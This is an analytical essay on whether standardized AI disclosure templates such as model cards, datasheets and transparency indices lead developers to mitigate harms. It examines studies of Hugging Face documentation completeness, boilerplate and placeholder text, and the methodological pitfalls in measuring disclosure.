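# Do standardized AI disclosure templates change what developers do, or do they only get filled in?

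## What AI disclosure templates ask for and how they could change behavior

An AI disclosure template is a fixed set of questions or headings that a developer fills in for a model, a dataset or a whole system. The best-known kinds are the model card, a short structured document on a model's uses, training, evaluation and limits, and the datasheet, which covers how a dataset was created, what it contains and how people should use it. Researchers proposed both in 2018 as voluntary practices. Developers have since published tens of thousands of model cards, and California and the European Union now require related disclosures. The people who ask for these documents usually want developers to find harms and reduce them, but a developer can fill in a template without doing either.

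Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, suggests a field headed "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" in its *Annotated Model Card Template*. The field contains the question "What are the known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model?" and has a subfield for recommendations about those issues. The developer of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity could leave the field blank, or could write that the model may reflect biases in its training data and is "not intended for production", a stock disclaimer that *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found in its survey of Hugging Face model cards.

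The developer could also report that the classifier does badly on comments containing the words "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", give a score for each word, and show how a later version does after a fix. Of the three entries, only this one describes a mitigation, meaning a change to a model, its data or its release that reduces a harm, as distinct from writing about the harm. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes a similar card for the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a comment-scoring service, with results for versions 1 and 5 side by side.

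However, the fix came before the card. Users of the first version ran into the problem, and the Perspective team changed the model. Mitchell and colleagues wrote the card afterward to demonstrate the format, so it did not cause the fix. They hoped that teams who wrote a card at every launch might catch such biases earlier. Judging whether templates change behavior therefore requires knowing whether an entry was written before or after the fix it describes.

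### Datasheets, model cards and the labels behind them

Both templates borrow from older labels. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had nothing comparable, so the paper proposed a datasheet with several dozen questions in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Some questions cover basic facts, such as who paid for the data and how many items it contains. Others are directly about harm, including one on whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment of some group and whether a future user could mitigate it.

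Gebru and colleagues mainly wanted datasheets to make dataset creators reflect on their work. They wanted creators to read every question before collecting any data, while it was still possible to change course. They opposed automating the process because that would work against this reflection. They also said that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about legal and ethical considerations when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them over the stages of the work. They also reworded questions so that they couldn't be answered with just yes or no. On the advice of outside lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the underlying facts instead. A field called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations"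 groups the uncomfortable questions together again, even though teams in the trial tended to avoid them in that arrangement.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a one- to two-page document that accompanies a model and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys, and Liang and colleagues trace model cards in general to nutrition labels and electronics datasheets. The proposal centers on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for groups such as older men or younger women, because an average would hide the differences. Commercial face recognition systems had failed disproportionately often on darker-skinned women, and people discovered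 the failures only after the systems were in use.

The card does not require developers to match each risk with a mitigation. Its ethical considerations section includes the prompt "What risk mitigation strategies were used during model development?" and a separate prompt about risks and harms. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarizes the section as covering foreseen risks and how developers mitigated them, but under the original card, a developer who did nothing to mitigate risks can say so and still complete it. A developer who cannot determine the risks may note that they remain unknown, and readers then cannot tell whether the developer made an honest search for them.

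Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would have broader uses than the questions on them suggest. Companies could use cards to decide which models to adopt, policymakers could learn how systems fail, and people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. But Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that standardization could soon prevent misleading cards, so they recommended outside audits as well.

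### From a filled field to a mitigation

A completed template field could lead to a mitigation in four ways. The person filling it in may notice a problem while writing, readers may choose other models, rivals and critics may compare developers, or a regulator or court may use the answer.

Filling in a template can make the person answering notice a problem, even if nobody reads the answers. For this to change the model, that person needs some power over it and has to answer while it is still easy to change. Hugging Face's guidance assigns the bias and risk parts of a model card to a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist, while the developer who runs the training helps mainly with limitations. One person may fill both roles, but otherwise the sociotechnic has to persuade the developer to fix any harm they find. Hugging Face's *User Studies* raises a similar worry that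 cards written by product managers detach the model's creators from the document. Software can also write the section without a human author. In *Add "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section to model card*, an automated account called giskard-bot posted a section generated from a scan of the model, with a caution about false positives. A developer might learn something by studying the scan, but could accept the text without doing so.

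Readers can put pressure on a developer by choosing other models, but only if they see the entry before they choose, understand it, care about it, and have a better model available. The developer must then notice the loss and connect it with the disclosed fault. Some evidence suggests that professional readers can use what cards contain. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined ten model cards and ten datasheets and found plenty of information that a software team could turn into requirements for its own product. However, they had looked for high-quality examples, and even these varied in detail.

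Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior. They added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately. That rewards having a card, but it does not show whether admitting a serious fault would gain or lose users, and a developer who fears losing them has a reason to stay vague. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that generative models often train on as much of the internet as possible, so a customer who objects to that practice may also have no better model to switch to.

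Comparison by rivals and critics requires less from ordinary readers, but it needs answers in the same form, preferably numbers from the same test, and someone with the skill and time to compare them. Both original papers make this harder by inviting developers to adapt the questions to their own circumstances. It also matters what people compare, because a performance ranking gives developers no credit for admitting limitations. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analyzed 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that documenting risks was strongly associated with reporting evaluations, but the 789 high performers they studied from the platform's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable.

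Regulators and courts can use a developer's answer as evidence that its product breaks a rule or that it misled customers. To do so, they need legal authority, staff who can check the claim, and penalties larger than what the developer would lose by answering honestly. Food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model, can get little enforcement. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration secured only two court injunctions for misleading labeling between 1998 and 2008. Competitors did some of the policing, as when the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over Coca-Cola's pomegranate claims.

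The routes can also interfere with each other. Noticing problems depends on candid answers, which a plaintiff could use against the developer. Gebru and colleagues warned at the outset that a datasheet could expose its owner to legal risk. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally stay silent when the penalties for silence are small and openness could bring large copyright or privacy claims. Disclosing too much in general terms is safer. They note that food labels listed sesame more often after it became a disclosable allergen, because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty. A developer who lists every conceivable bias without measuring any is making a similar calculation.

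### Two accounts of mandatory disclosure

Scholars of regulation were debating these mechanisms well before model cards existed. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen policies that make organizations publish specific facts. They described a cycle in which a discloser publishes information, some users act differently because of it, and the discloser notices and responds. They say a policy has *effects* if it changes behavior, and is *effective* only if the changes advance the policy's aim. Shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat have changed their behavior without reducing heart disease. Similarly, a developer who responds to criticism by dropping the unflattering test from the next model card has changed behavior without advancing the aim of disclosure.

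Fung and colleagues' main example of success is the restaurant grading system in Los Angeles County. Inspectors score a kitchen on about a hundred criteria, and the restaurant posts the result at its entrance as an A, B or C. Restaurants with a C lost revenue, and the research available in 2007 suggested that hygiene improved and fewer people went to the hospital with food-related illness. Fung and colleagues attribute this to how well the grade fits into a diner's decision. The grade tells diners something useful, they see it when they are choosing where to eat, and they understand it because they know letter grades from school.

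They contrast it with the safety data sheets that US employers must provide for hazardous chemicals. One study found that workers could understand only about 60 percent of the contents, and many could neither change jobs easily nor persuade managers to use other chemicals. A model card looks much more like the chemical sheet than the letter grade. But complex disclosures can still work if intermediaries use them. Few mortgage applicants consulted the lending data that US banks must publish, but community groups used it to document racial discrimination and press banks to change their lending.

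Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure rarely succeeds this way and that failure is built into the method. They describe the typical recipient as a novice making an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or a cancer treatment. For disclosure to help, lawmakers must choose the right problem and specify the right information in the right amount. Disclosers must interpret the mandate, assemble the data and resist the temptation to evade. Recipients must then obtain the information, understand it and analyze it. Failure at any step is enough to defeat the purpose. They argue that even apparent successes are generally not worthwhile, and that a disclosure rule can take the place of better regulation.

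Ben-Shahar (2014) argues in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, replies that this thesis overreaches and ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not deny that information can help people, and Fung and colleagues found many costly failures, so the two camps mainly disagree about how often every step from disclosure to changed behavior succeeds. For AI templates, that depends on who is reading. Many readers of model cards are engineers who choose models as part of their job, and a regulator or newspaper can hire experts, so the argument that readers won't understand disclosures is somewhat weaker here. The argument about disclosers is just as strong, because a developer can interpret a vague question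 narrowly and outsiders will struggle to tell. Both accounts focus on information that reaches other people, so they are less useful for understanding what developers notice while filling in a template, although Fung and colleagues do mention that factory managers used published pollution data to set their own goals.

### Four rungs: present, substantive, accurate, acted upon

Since the chain can break in so many places, it helps to place an entry on a ladder. The toxicity classifier supplies the examples.

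| Rung | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The field has some content | "The model may have biases" |
| Substantive | The answer is specific enough to the model for someone to check it or act on it | The card gives a low score for comments containing the word "gay" |
| Accurate | The answer is true and not misleading | An outsider who repeats the test gets the same score |
| Acted upon | The answer, or the work of producing it, leads to a mitigation | The developer changes the model because of the score, and the next version does better |

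A count of filled fields shows only that the fields were filled, not that the information is accurate or that developers considered it. Liang and colleagues found that automated model-building tools appeared to have generated about 85 percent of the environmental impact sections on Hugging Face. The emissions figures in those sections may well be right, but they could have been published without any developer looking at them.

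A disclosure can be specific and still be wrong. Nutrition labels give specific numbers, but 48 percent of the products that the Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. Claims about AI training data are even harder to check. For example, an outsider who can only query a finished model cannot find out whether people consented to the use of their data.

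Even an accurate answer may change nothing. The other sample card from Mitchell and colleagues covers a smile detector. When it predicted a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and the paper suggests that further training on images of older men might help. The card was only a demonstration, so the lack of a fix is not a failing. But a developer could report the same fault just as accurately in a card for a commercial product and still not fix it.

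An uninformative answer can understate a template's effect. A developer might find a fault while drafting the card, fix it, and then write "no known issues". This is a null answer, which may be true, evasive or unconsidered. Here the template changed what the developer did, but the card looks the same as one from a developer who never checked. Telling the two apart takes evidence about the model before and after the card was drafted, which a finished card seldom provides.

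## How to count completed fields, and what the counts show

Researchers have most often measured whether a field has any content, because they can check this from the documents alone. Yet published figures for the share of Hugging Face model cards that cover evaluation or its metrics range from about 7 percent to more than 90 percent. Most of that gap comes from choices the researchers made before they started counting.

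### Choices that set a completion rate

A researcher counting completed fields has to decide which models to include. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so a complete listing mixes the products of large companies with student projects and repackaged copies of other people's models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,669,509 public repositories, the folders in which developers publish their models. It kept the 66,909 that were at least six months old, were at least 300 MiB in size and had at least two likes. The likes rule alone removed about 900,000. These filters suit a study of popularity, but they leave only 2.5 percent of the repositories, and a completion rate for those would be weak evidence about the rest.

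The researcher also has to choose a denominator. Dividing the number of limitations sections by the number of all models, including those without a card, gives a much lower rate than dividing by the number of cards.

Fields are hard to detect because developers rarely use the same headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information about usage and 8 for the license. Liang and colleagues therefore searched both headings and text for keywords, so that a mention of CO2 would count as an environmental impact section. They report that this method categorized 89.51 percent of sections and take that as evidence that it is reliable, but some of those sections could be in the wrong category.

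People who read the cards can apply a stricter test. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four annotators checked the cards of 500 models against 39 elements of Hugging Face's template, and marked an element as fully documented only if the card included everything the template specifies for it. Even in the card they used as a near-ideal example, for the small language model distilgpt2, they found nothing on training hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

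Software can read millions of model cards, but researchers can easily mistake its errors for findings. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, compared the words in 1,576,152 Hugging Face documentation files with those in a draft standard for AI documentation. They report that 28 words from the draft never occur in any of the files. The list includes "available", "number" and "which", so a processing error is a much more likely explanation than a real absence. They nevertheless suggest that developers leave out "reliability", which is also on the list, because reliability is an open research problem.

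Finally, a count can treat every model equally or give more weight to models that people use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records for 2,942,466 Hugging Face models, of which only 97,940, or 3.3 percent, had more than 100 downloads. An unweighted count of the whole platform therefore mostly describes models that few people have downloaded.

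### The 2022 baseline

The count by Liang and colleagues is old, but it covers all of Hugging Face and states its denominators clearly enough for others to recalculate the percentages. On October 1, 2022, the platform had 74,970 model repositories, and 32,111 of them had a model card. That is 42.8 percent, although the paper also gives the share as 44.2 percent in one place. Models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of all downloads.

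The table shows how often five sections had content. The middle column is the rate among cards multiplied by 32,111 and divided by 74,970.

| Section | Share of model cards | Share of all repositories | Share of the 100 most downloaded cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 31.8% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 7.5% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 6.6% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 6.2% | 67% |
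| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 0.9% | 9% |

Of the 32,111 cards, 17.4 percent, or about 5,590, have a limitations section. That is 7.5 percent of all repositories. The first rate measures how often developers who write a card discuss limitations, and the second measures how often a model on the platform comes with any such discussion. The best measure of what users see would be the share of downloads that went to models with a limitations section, but Liang and colleagues do not report it. The 39 percent figure for the most downloaded cards is only a rough substitute.

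The choice of denominator matters most when a platform or a law makes cards compulsory. Suppose that all 42,859 models without a card had been given one, and that 10 percent of the new cards discussed limitations. The share of cards discussing limitations would have fallen from 17.4 to 13.2 percent, which looks like a failure, even though the share of all models with such a card would have risen from 7.5 to 13.2 percent. Anyone judging a mandate by completion rates should therefore choose the denominator in advance and include the models that had no card before the rule.

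Neither rate covers documentation that developers publish outside the template, so both probably understate what developers have disclosed overall. A model with no card may still have a research paper or a GitHub page that discusses its limitations at length.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how the rates changed over time, holding the type of model constant. The share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.23 percentage points a week, and the share with an environmental section rose by 0.02 points, partly because automated tools wrote most of those sections. The rate for limitations fell by 0.28 points a week, and the rates for evaluation and uses fell by less than 0.1 points. They attribute the decline in limitations sections to growing reluctance to discuss limitations. They may be right, but the number of repositories was doubling every 22 weeks, so many new developers writing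 quick cards could have caused the same decline even if established developers had not become more reluctant.

### Headings without content

A smaller study from the same year shows that counting headings can inflate a rate. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) collected every Hugging Face card on July 4, 2022. They found non-empty cards for 39.6 percent of 55,280 models and 28.5 percent of 6,758 datasets. Two of the researchers then sorted random samples of 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards by hand and checked whether the text under each heading matched the heading.

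An intended use heading appeared in 52.4 percent of the sampled model cards, but the section was empty in 31 percent of the cards, so only about a fifth had any text there. A training data heading appeared in 57.7 percent of cards, and the section was empty in 30.2 percent. In 21.6 percent of cards, the text in the model details section didn't match its heading.

Of the 378 model cards, only 6.9 percent had a section on metrics, and only one card (0.3 percent) had a section on ethical considerations. The second figure is low partly because the researchers sorted sections by the headings in the original model card proposal, while Hugging Face's own template puts ethical matters under "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". A developer could follow the platform's template and still have no section called "Ethical Considerations".

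The dataset cards are a better test, because Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared each card with the platform's own standard. Hugging Face enforced that standard, so every sampled card had all the top-level sections, and a count of headings would have put each section at 100 percent. When the researchers looked for content, they found at least some in 68 percent of dataset description sections and 67 percent of structure sections, but in only 17 percent of sections on how the dataset was created and 9 percent of sections on considerations for using it, where a creator would discuss biases and known limitations. Since fewer than three in ten datasets had a card at all, only about 2.6 percent of datasets on the platform had any content in the considerations section.

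Cards also rarely included details that would help someone trace responsibility. They named the people who curated the data in 21 percent of cases, described its source in 18 percent, and identified the annotators, who label the data for training, in 12 percent. Licensing information appeared in 41 percent. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which analyzed a more recent collection of model and data cards, reports that data cards were considerably more complete, mainly because of their technical sections. Coverage of privacy, ethics and limitations remained thin.

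### Newer counts

More models now have some kind of card. On December 22, 2025, Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face, and 67 percent had a README, the file in which the platform stores a model card, up from 43 percent in 2022. But a README can contain anything. Fourteen of them held model parameters, apparently uploaded by mistake. The two most common words across the rest were "information" and "needed", which suggests that many developers had left the placeholder "More information needed" in place.

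Mamirov and colleagues report much better coverage in the cards. Of their 100 cards, more than 90 percent covered model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60 percent mentioned bias and fairness. They say that several critical categories fell below 50 percent, but the only rate that low they quote is for interpretability, at about 20 percent.

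Evaluation coverage probably did not rise from 15 to over 90 percent in three years. The 100 cards span many kinds and sizes of model, unlike a random sample from a platform full of abandoned uploads. The researchers also counted a category as present if the card made even a superficial statement about it anywhere, without requiring a section. They recorded depth separately and found that cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail. With 100 cards of this kind, the contrast between technical and safety topics is more reliable than the percentages.

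Erfan and colleagues made the largest recent count of individual fields. They used an automated tool to produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's identity, license, data and documentation, for each of 97,940 models. The tool found a license for 73.1 percent of models, datasets for 39.4 percent, technical limitations for 16.7 percent and a safety risk assessment for 9.8 percent. It found energy consumption for 19 models.

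The same tool found no intended use, ethical considerations or evaluation metrics for any model. It probably failed to extract those fields, since half of the hand-sorted cards from 2022 had an intended use heading and about a fifth had text under it. The limitations figure is close to the 17.4 percent from 2022 and so gives no sign of a large improvement, but the populations and methods differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

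The tool's overall score requires even more caution. The average was 54 out of 100, which Erfan and colleagues call moderately complete. But 20 of those points came from required fields such as the serial number and version of the inventory file, which the tool generates itself. Every model received full marks for these fields, and the lowest total was 46.6. Models averaged 19.5 percent on the part of the score that covers model card content. A score that combines automatic fields with difficult ones can be moderately high even when developers have written almost nothing.

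### What the largest developers disclose

Hugging Face counts are of little use for studying companies such as OpenAI and Google, which publish much of their documentation elsewhere. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers these companies. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators for its flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the indicators into 34 "upstream" indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 "downstream" indicators on how people use the model and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and the company can then contest the result or disclose more. In 2025 the two scorers agreed 89.4 percent of the time, and scores rose by an average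 of 9.7 points after companies responded.

Each indicator on the index specifies what a disclosure must contain to earn a point, so filling in the field isn't enough. But the conduct disclosed doesn't have to be good, and a company can earn a point by describing a practice that critics dislike. For some indicators, it can also earn one by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

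| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the apparent rise in openness in 2024 came from a change in procedure. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to disclose previously unpublished information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, when openness appeared to fall, the researchers contacted 23 companies and only 7 agreed to report. They scored 6 of the others anyway, partly to include Chinese developers for the first time, and left out the remaining 10, which had declined or not replied.

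The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and 9 were unchanged. The researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, in several cases to make them stricter. Under the earlier rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as uninformative as "text generation". Under the new rule, it has to disclose which capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have lost points.

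This makes the fall from 58 to 41 weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Drops in individual companies' scores, such as Meta's 29 points and Mistral's 37, are weak evidence for the same reason. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI submitted no reports in 2025, and the last two tied for the lowest score, 14. The three top scorers all submitted reports, but Anthropic came fourth without one, so a missing report does not always lead to a low score. Tracking the same disclosure over time gives better evidence of retreat. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. It disclosed none of these in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

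Comparisons within 2025 are safer, because every company faced the same indicators. All 13 published terms of use and a change log, and 12 published evaluations of what their models can do. Only 4 evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, which readers need to know to judge whether high scores reflect ability or memorization. None gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Ten disclosed nothing substantial about environmental impact.

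The indicators on mitigation follow the steps that a disclosure template is supposed to encourage. Nine companies disclosed which risks they considered, and eight listed the mitigations they applied after the main stage of training. Five matched those mitigations to particular risks. Three published an evaluation of whether the mitigations worked, and none released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat it. Wan and colleagues measured disclosure, so some companies may have tested their mitigations privately, but they didn't disclose enough for outsiders to check whether a mitigation reduced the risk.

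A different scoring system can reverse a company's ranking. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade public documentation for 50 models, with 45 percent of the weight on safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI scored about 80 percent, near the top. The transparency index had given xAI no points for risks or for mitigations in the model, so weighting alone cannot explain the difference. The index scored Grok 3, while the later study also reviewed documents for Grok 4.1, so xAI may have published more in between. The language models may also have graded too leniently. In either case, readers need the list of questions behind a transparency score to interpret it.

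### Which fields developers fill, and how far popularity predicts it

Despite their differences, the counts show developers neglecting the same fields. Developers usually describe what a model is, how they trained it and how to run it. They write much less about what harm it might do, where its data came from and how it affects the environment. This holds for both hobbyists and large companies, although many large companies also withhold technical details that hobbyists share. Ten of the 13 companies in the index did not disclose the amount of computing used to train their model, the energy used or the carbon emitted, while training was the section that Hugging Face developers filled in most often.

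Effort explains some of this, because software can fill in training settings automatically but someone has to investigate a model's biases. Self-interest probably explains more. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model and terms of use help a company defend itself in court, while risk results add to the legal exposure that already discourages openness about training data. Yet at least some commercial developers can disclose upstream information fully, since IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

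Developers who discuss limitations tend to do so at length. In the 1,000 most downloaded cards that Liang and colleagues examined, limitations sections averaged 151 words, nearly as long as training sections, but only 22.1 percent of the cards had one. Getting developers to write a limitations section at all therefore seems harder than getting them to write a longer one.

Popular models tend to have fuller cards, but popularity is a poor predictor of whether a particular field is filled in. Wu and colleagues compared the top tenth of their 66,909 models by monthly downloads with the bottom 80 percent. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. This is a small effect by the usual statistical thresholds because the two groups overlap heavily. Cards in the popular group also had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. The groups differed negligibly,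 if at all, in how often the cards' metadata included performance results.

Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier on 26 features of each model, and it ranked a random popular model above a random unpopular one about 86 percent of the time. Card length was the most useful feature. Well-known developers have both more users and more staff to write documentation, so this result doesn't show that long cards attract users. Liang and colleagues separately tested whether cards attract users by adding them to existing models.

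The relationship between downloads and documentation may disappear among the most popular models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked models by downloads and by how many words their cards shared with the draft standard. The correlation was about 0.3 in two samples that covered a wide range of downloads, and −0.04 among the most popular models. They take this to mean that popular models all have adequate documentation. But the samples were small (one had 16 cards, another about 40 popular models), and shared vocabulary is a crude measure of quality. The 2022 figures also weaken that interpretation, since 61 of the 100 most downloaded cards had no limitations section.

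A link to research seems to be a better predictor of whether limitations are documented. Erfan and colleagues found documented technical limitations for 49 percent of models that cited a paper and declared a dataset, compared with 7 percent of models that did neither. The tool's errors could affect both groups, but only very uneven errors would produce a gap that large. Researchers may be more candid about faults, or they may just have a limitations section in their paper to copy into the card.

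## How to tell a real answer from boilerplate or "none"

A researcher who counts any text in a field as an answer treats a measured error rate the same as a sentence that came with the template. To tell them apart, the researcher has to sort entries by content. Software can do the early steps of this sorting on millions of model cards, but the later steps need a person who knows something about the model.

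### Five kinds of entry

The examples below are possible entries in the limitations field of the toxicity classifier.

| Kind of entry | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | A heading with nothing under it | Software checks for text under the heading |
| Placeholder: text that the template or a tool supplied and nobody changed | "More information needed" | Software compares the entry with a list of known strings |
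| Null answer | "None" | Software finds the word, and a reader judges whether it is plausible |
| Boilerplate: wording so general or widely reused that it says nothing particular about the model | "The model may reflect biases in its training data" | Software finds widely shared phrases, and a reader catches paraphrases |
| Substantive answer: specific enough for someone to check or act on | "The model flags 31 percent of harmless comments containing the word 'gay'" | A reader decides, with help from software that finds numbers and names |

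The table works best when followed in order. For example, template text left in a field may mention bias several times, and a keyword search will count it as a discussion of bias unless the researcher removes it first. Many entries also mix several kinds of text, so a workable rule is to sort each sentence and classify the field by its most informative one. A measured error rate then still counts, even if it follows three stock disclaimers.

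A reader can check for boilerplate by imagining the sentence on another model's card. A warning about biased training data would apply equally to almost any text classifier, but the 31 percent figure would not. Some sentences fall in between. Liang and colleagues quote a developer who warned that a model "may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model", the older language model it was built on. That is true of everything built on BERT, so the warning is closer to boilerplate unless the developer names one of the biases.

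Disclaimers can also be boilerplate. Liang and colleagues found them in 11.6 percent of all limitations sections, but in about 89 percent of those on the 100 most downloaded model cards. The warning that a medical model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" is informative because it names a use that somebody might well try, whereas "Not intended for production" excludes nearly every use without giving a reason.

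One way to judge a null answer is to ask whether the question applies to the model. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) rearranged 48 long, popular Hugging Face cards under the headings of the original model card proposal. They found nothing to put under decision thresholds (the scores above which a classifier answers yes) for 45 of the cards, and nothing under intersectional results (results for combinations of groups, such as older women) for 44. A model that generates text usually has no decision threshold, so "not applicable" would often be true under that heading. It would be much less convincing under intersectional results, since many of these models handle language or images involving people.

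The other clue is whether the developer explains what they checked. "We compared error rates for 12 identity terms and found no gap above 2 percentage points" reports no problem, but it is a substantive answer because someone can repeat the comparison. Answers that say only "none" are best reported as a separate category. If 20 of 100 cards have a substantive answer and another 15 say only "none", then between 20 and 35 percent have an adequate answer, depending on how many of the "none" answers are true.

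### What remains after removing placeholders

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, made the largest count that screens out placeholders. On June 15, 2024, Hugging Face had 700,072 model repositories. They excluded those with restricted access and kept 456,545 that looked ready to use, for example because they had usage instructions or a tag naming the model's task. They then ran a tool from Hugging Face's ethics team that detects whether certain sections have content, and used pattern matching to discard these strings:

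- "More information needed", with or without square brackets or a period
- "More information needed for further recommendations."
- a sentence about users, "both direct and downstream", who "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model"
- that sentence followed by the request for more information

The sentence about users is the most misleading of these. It contains the words "risks", "biases" and "limitations", so a keyword search would count it as a discussion of all three.

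After this screening, 15.9 percent of the models had a documented evaluation, 2.2 percent had documented risks or limitations, and 0.7 percent had reported carbon emissions. Only about 0.1 percent, or several hundred models, had all three. The 2.2 percent figure probably still overstates the share of substantive answers, because Chakraborti and colleagues did not judge whether the risk text was adequate, so a statement like "The model may have biases" would count.

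The 2.2 percent is a share of models, with or without a card, so it can't be compared directly with the 17.4 percent of cards that had a limitations section in 2022. As a share of models, the 2022 figure was 7.5 percent. The difference between 7.5 and 2.2 percent still doesn't show that most of those sections were placeholders, because Chakraborti and colleagues studied a filtered set of models two years later and detected sections differently.

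They say that even as a share of cards, risk documentation was much rarer than Liang and colleagues had reported, but they don't give the rate. Their other figures imply that at most about 14 percent of cards documented risks. They counted every model without a card as having no evaluation, so at least 15.9 percent of the models had a card, and 2.2 divided by 15.9 is about 14 percent. The rate would be about 3 percent if two-thirds of the models had a card, which was roughly the share across the platform in late 2025.

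The rate seems to have been lower than 17.4 percent, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from removing placeholders. To find out, a researcher would need to run one detector twice on the same cards, once with the placeholder strings and once without.

### Which models have risk documentation

Chakraborti and colleagues also examined which models were more likely to have risk documentation, using the 7,092 models with known size and training data that met their definition of open source. (The abstract gives 7,902, but the results table gives 7,092, which matches the 7,093 qualifying models minus one outlier.) These models were better documented than most, with risk text for 7.9 percent of them.

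Models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having risk documentation, after controlling for characteristics such as model size, team size and popularity. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the probability is less than 2.5 times as high. If a model without a documented evaluation had a 5 percent chance of documenting risks, a similar model with one would have about a 12 percent chance. If the first model's chance were 50 percent, the second's would be about 71 percent.

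This is an association, so evaluating a model may not be what leads a developer to write about its risks. The association with carbon reporting was much stronger, as models with a reported carbon footprint had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks. Developers don't learn about bias by measuring emissions, so a general habit of filling in cards probably explains part of both results. Chakraborti and colleagues found no clear sign that models trained on medical, legal or financial data were more likely to have risk documentation, although mistakes in those fields can be especially harmful.

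Chakraborti and colleagues found a different result when they looked separately at 789 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. Models with accuracy one standard deviation higher had about 53 percent lower odds of documenting risks. They suggest that competing on performance alone can undermine accountability. That is plausible, but many high scorers may also have been quick variants of existing models, with little documentation of any kind.

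The size of the leaderboard effect is also uncertain. Only about 69 of the 789 models (8.7 percent) had risk documentation, and the regression used 24 predictors. That is fewer than three documented models per predictor, too few for a precise estimate.

### Sections that software wrote

Some text is specific to a model even though no developer wrote it, as with most of the environmental impact sections in the 2022 survey. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 374 contained the phrase "Model Trained Using AutoNLP" and 168 contained "Model Trained Using AutoTrain". AutoNLP and AutoTrain are automated tools for building models, and the wording matched their template. Without those 542, only 97 sections remain, and the share of cards with an environmental section falls from 2.0 to 0.3 percent. Other tools may have generated some of those 97.

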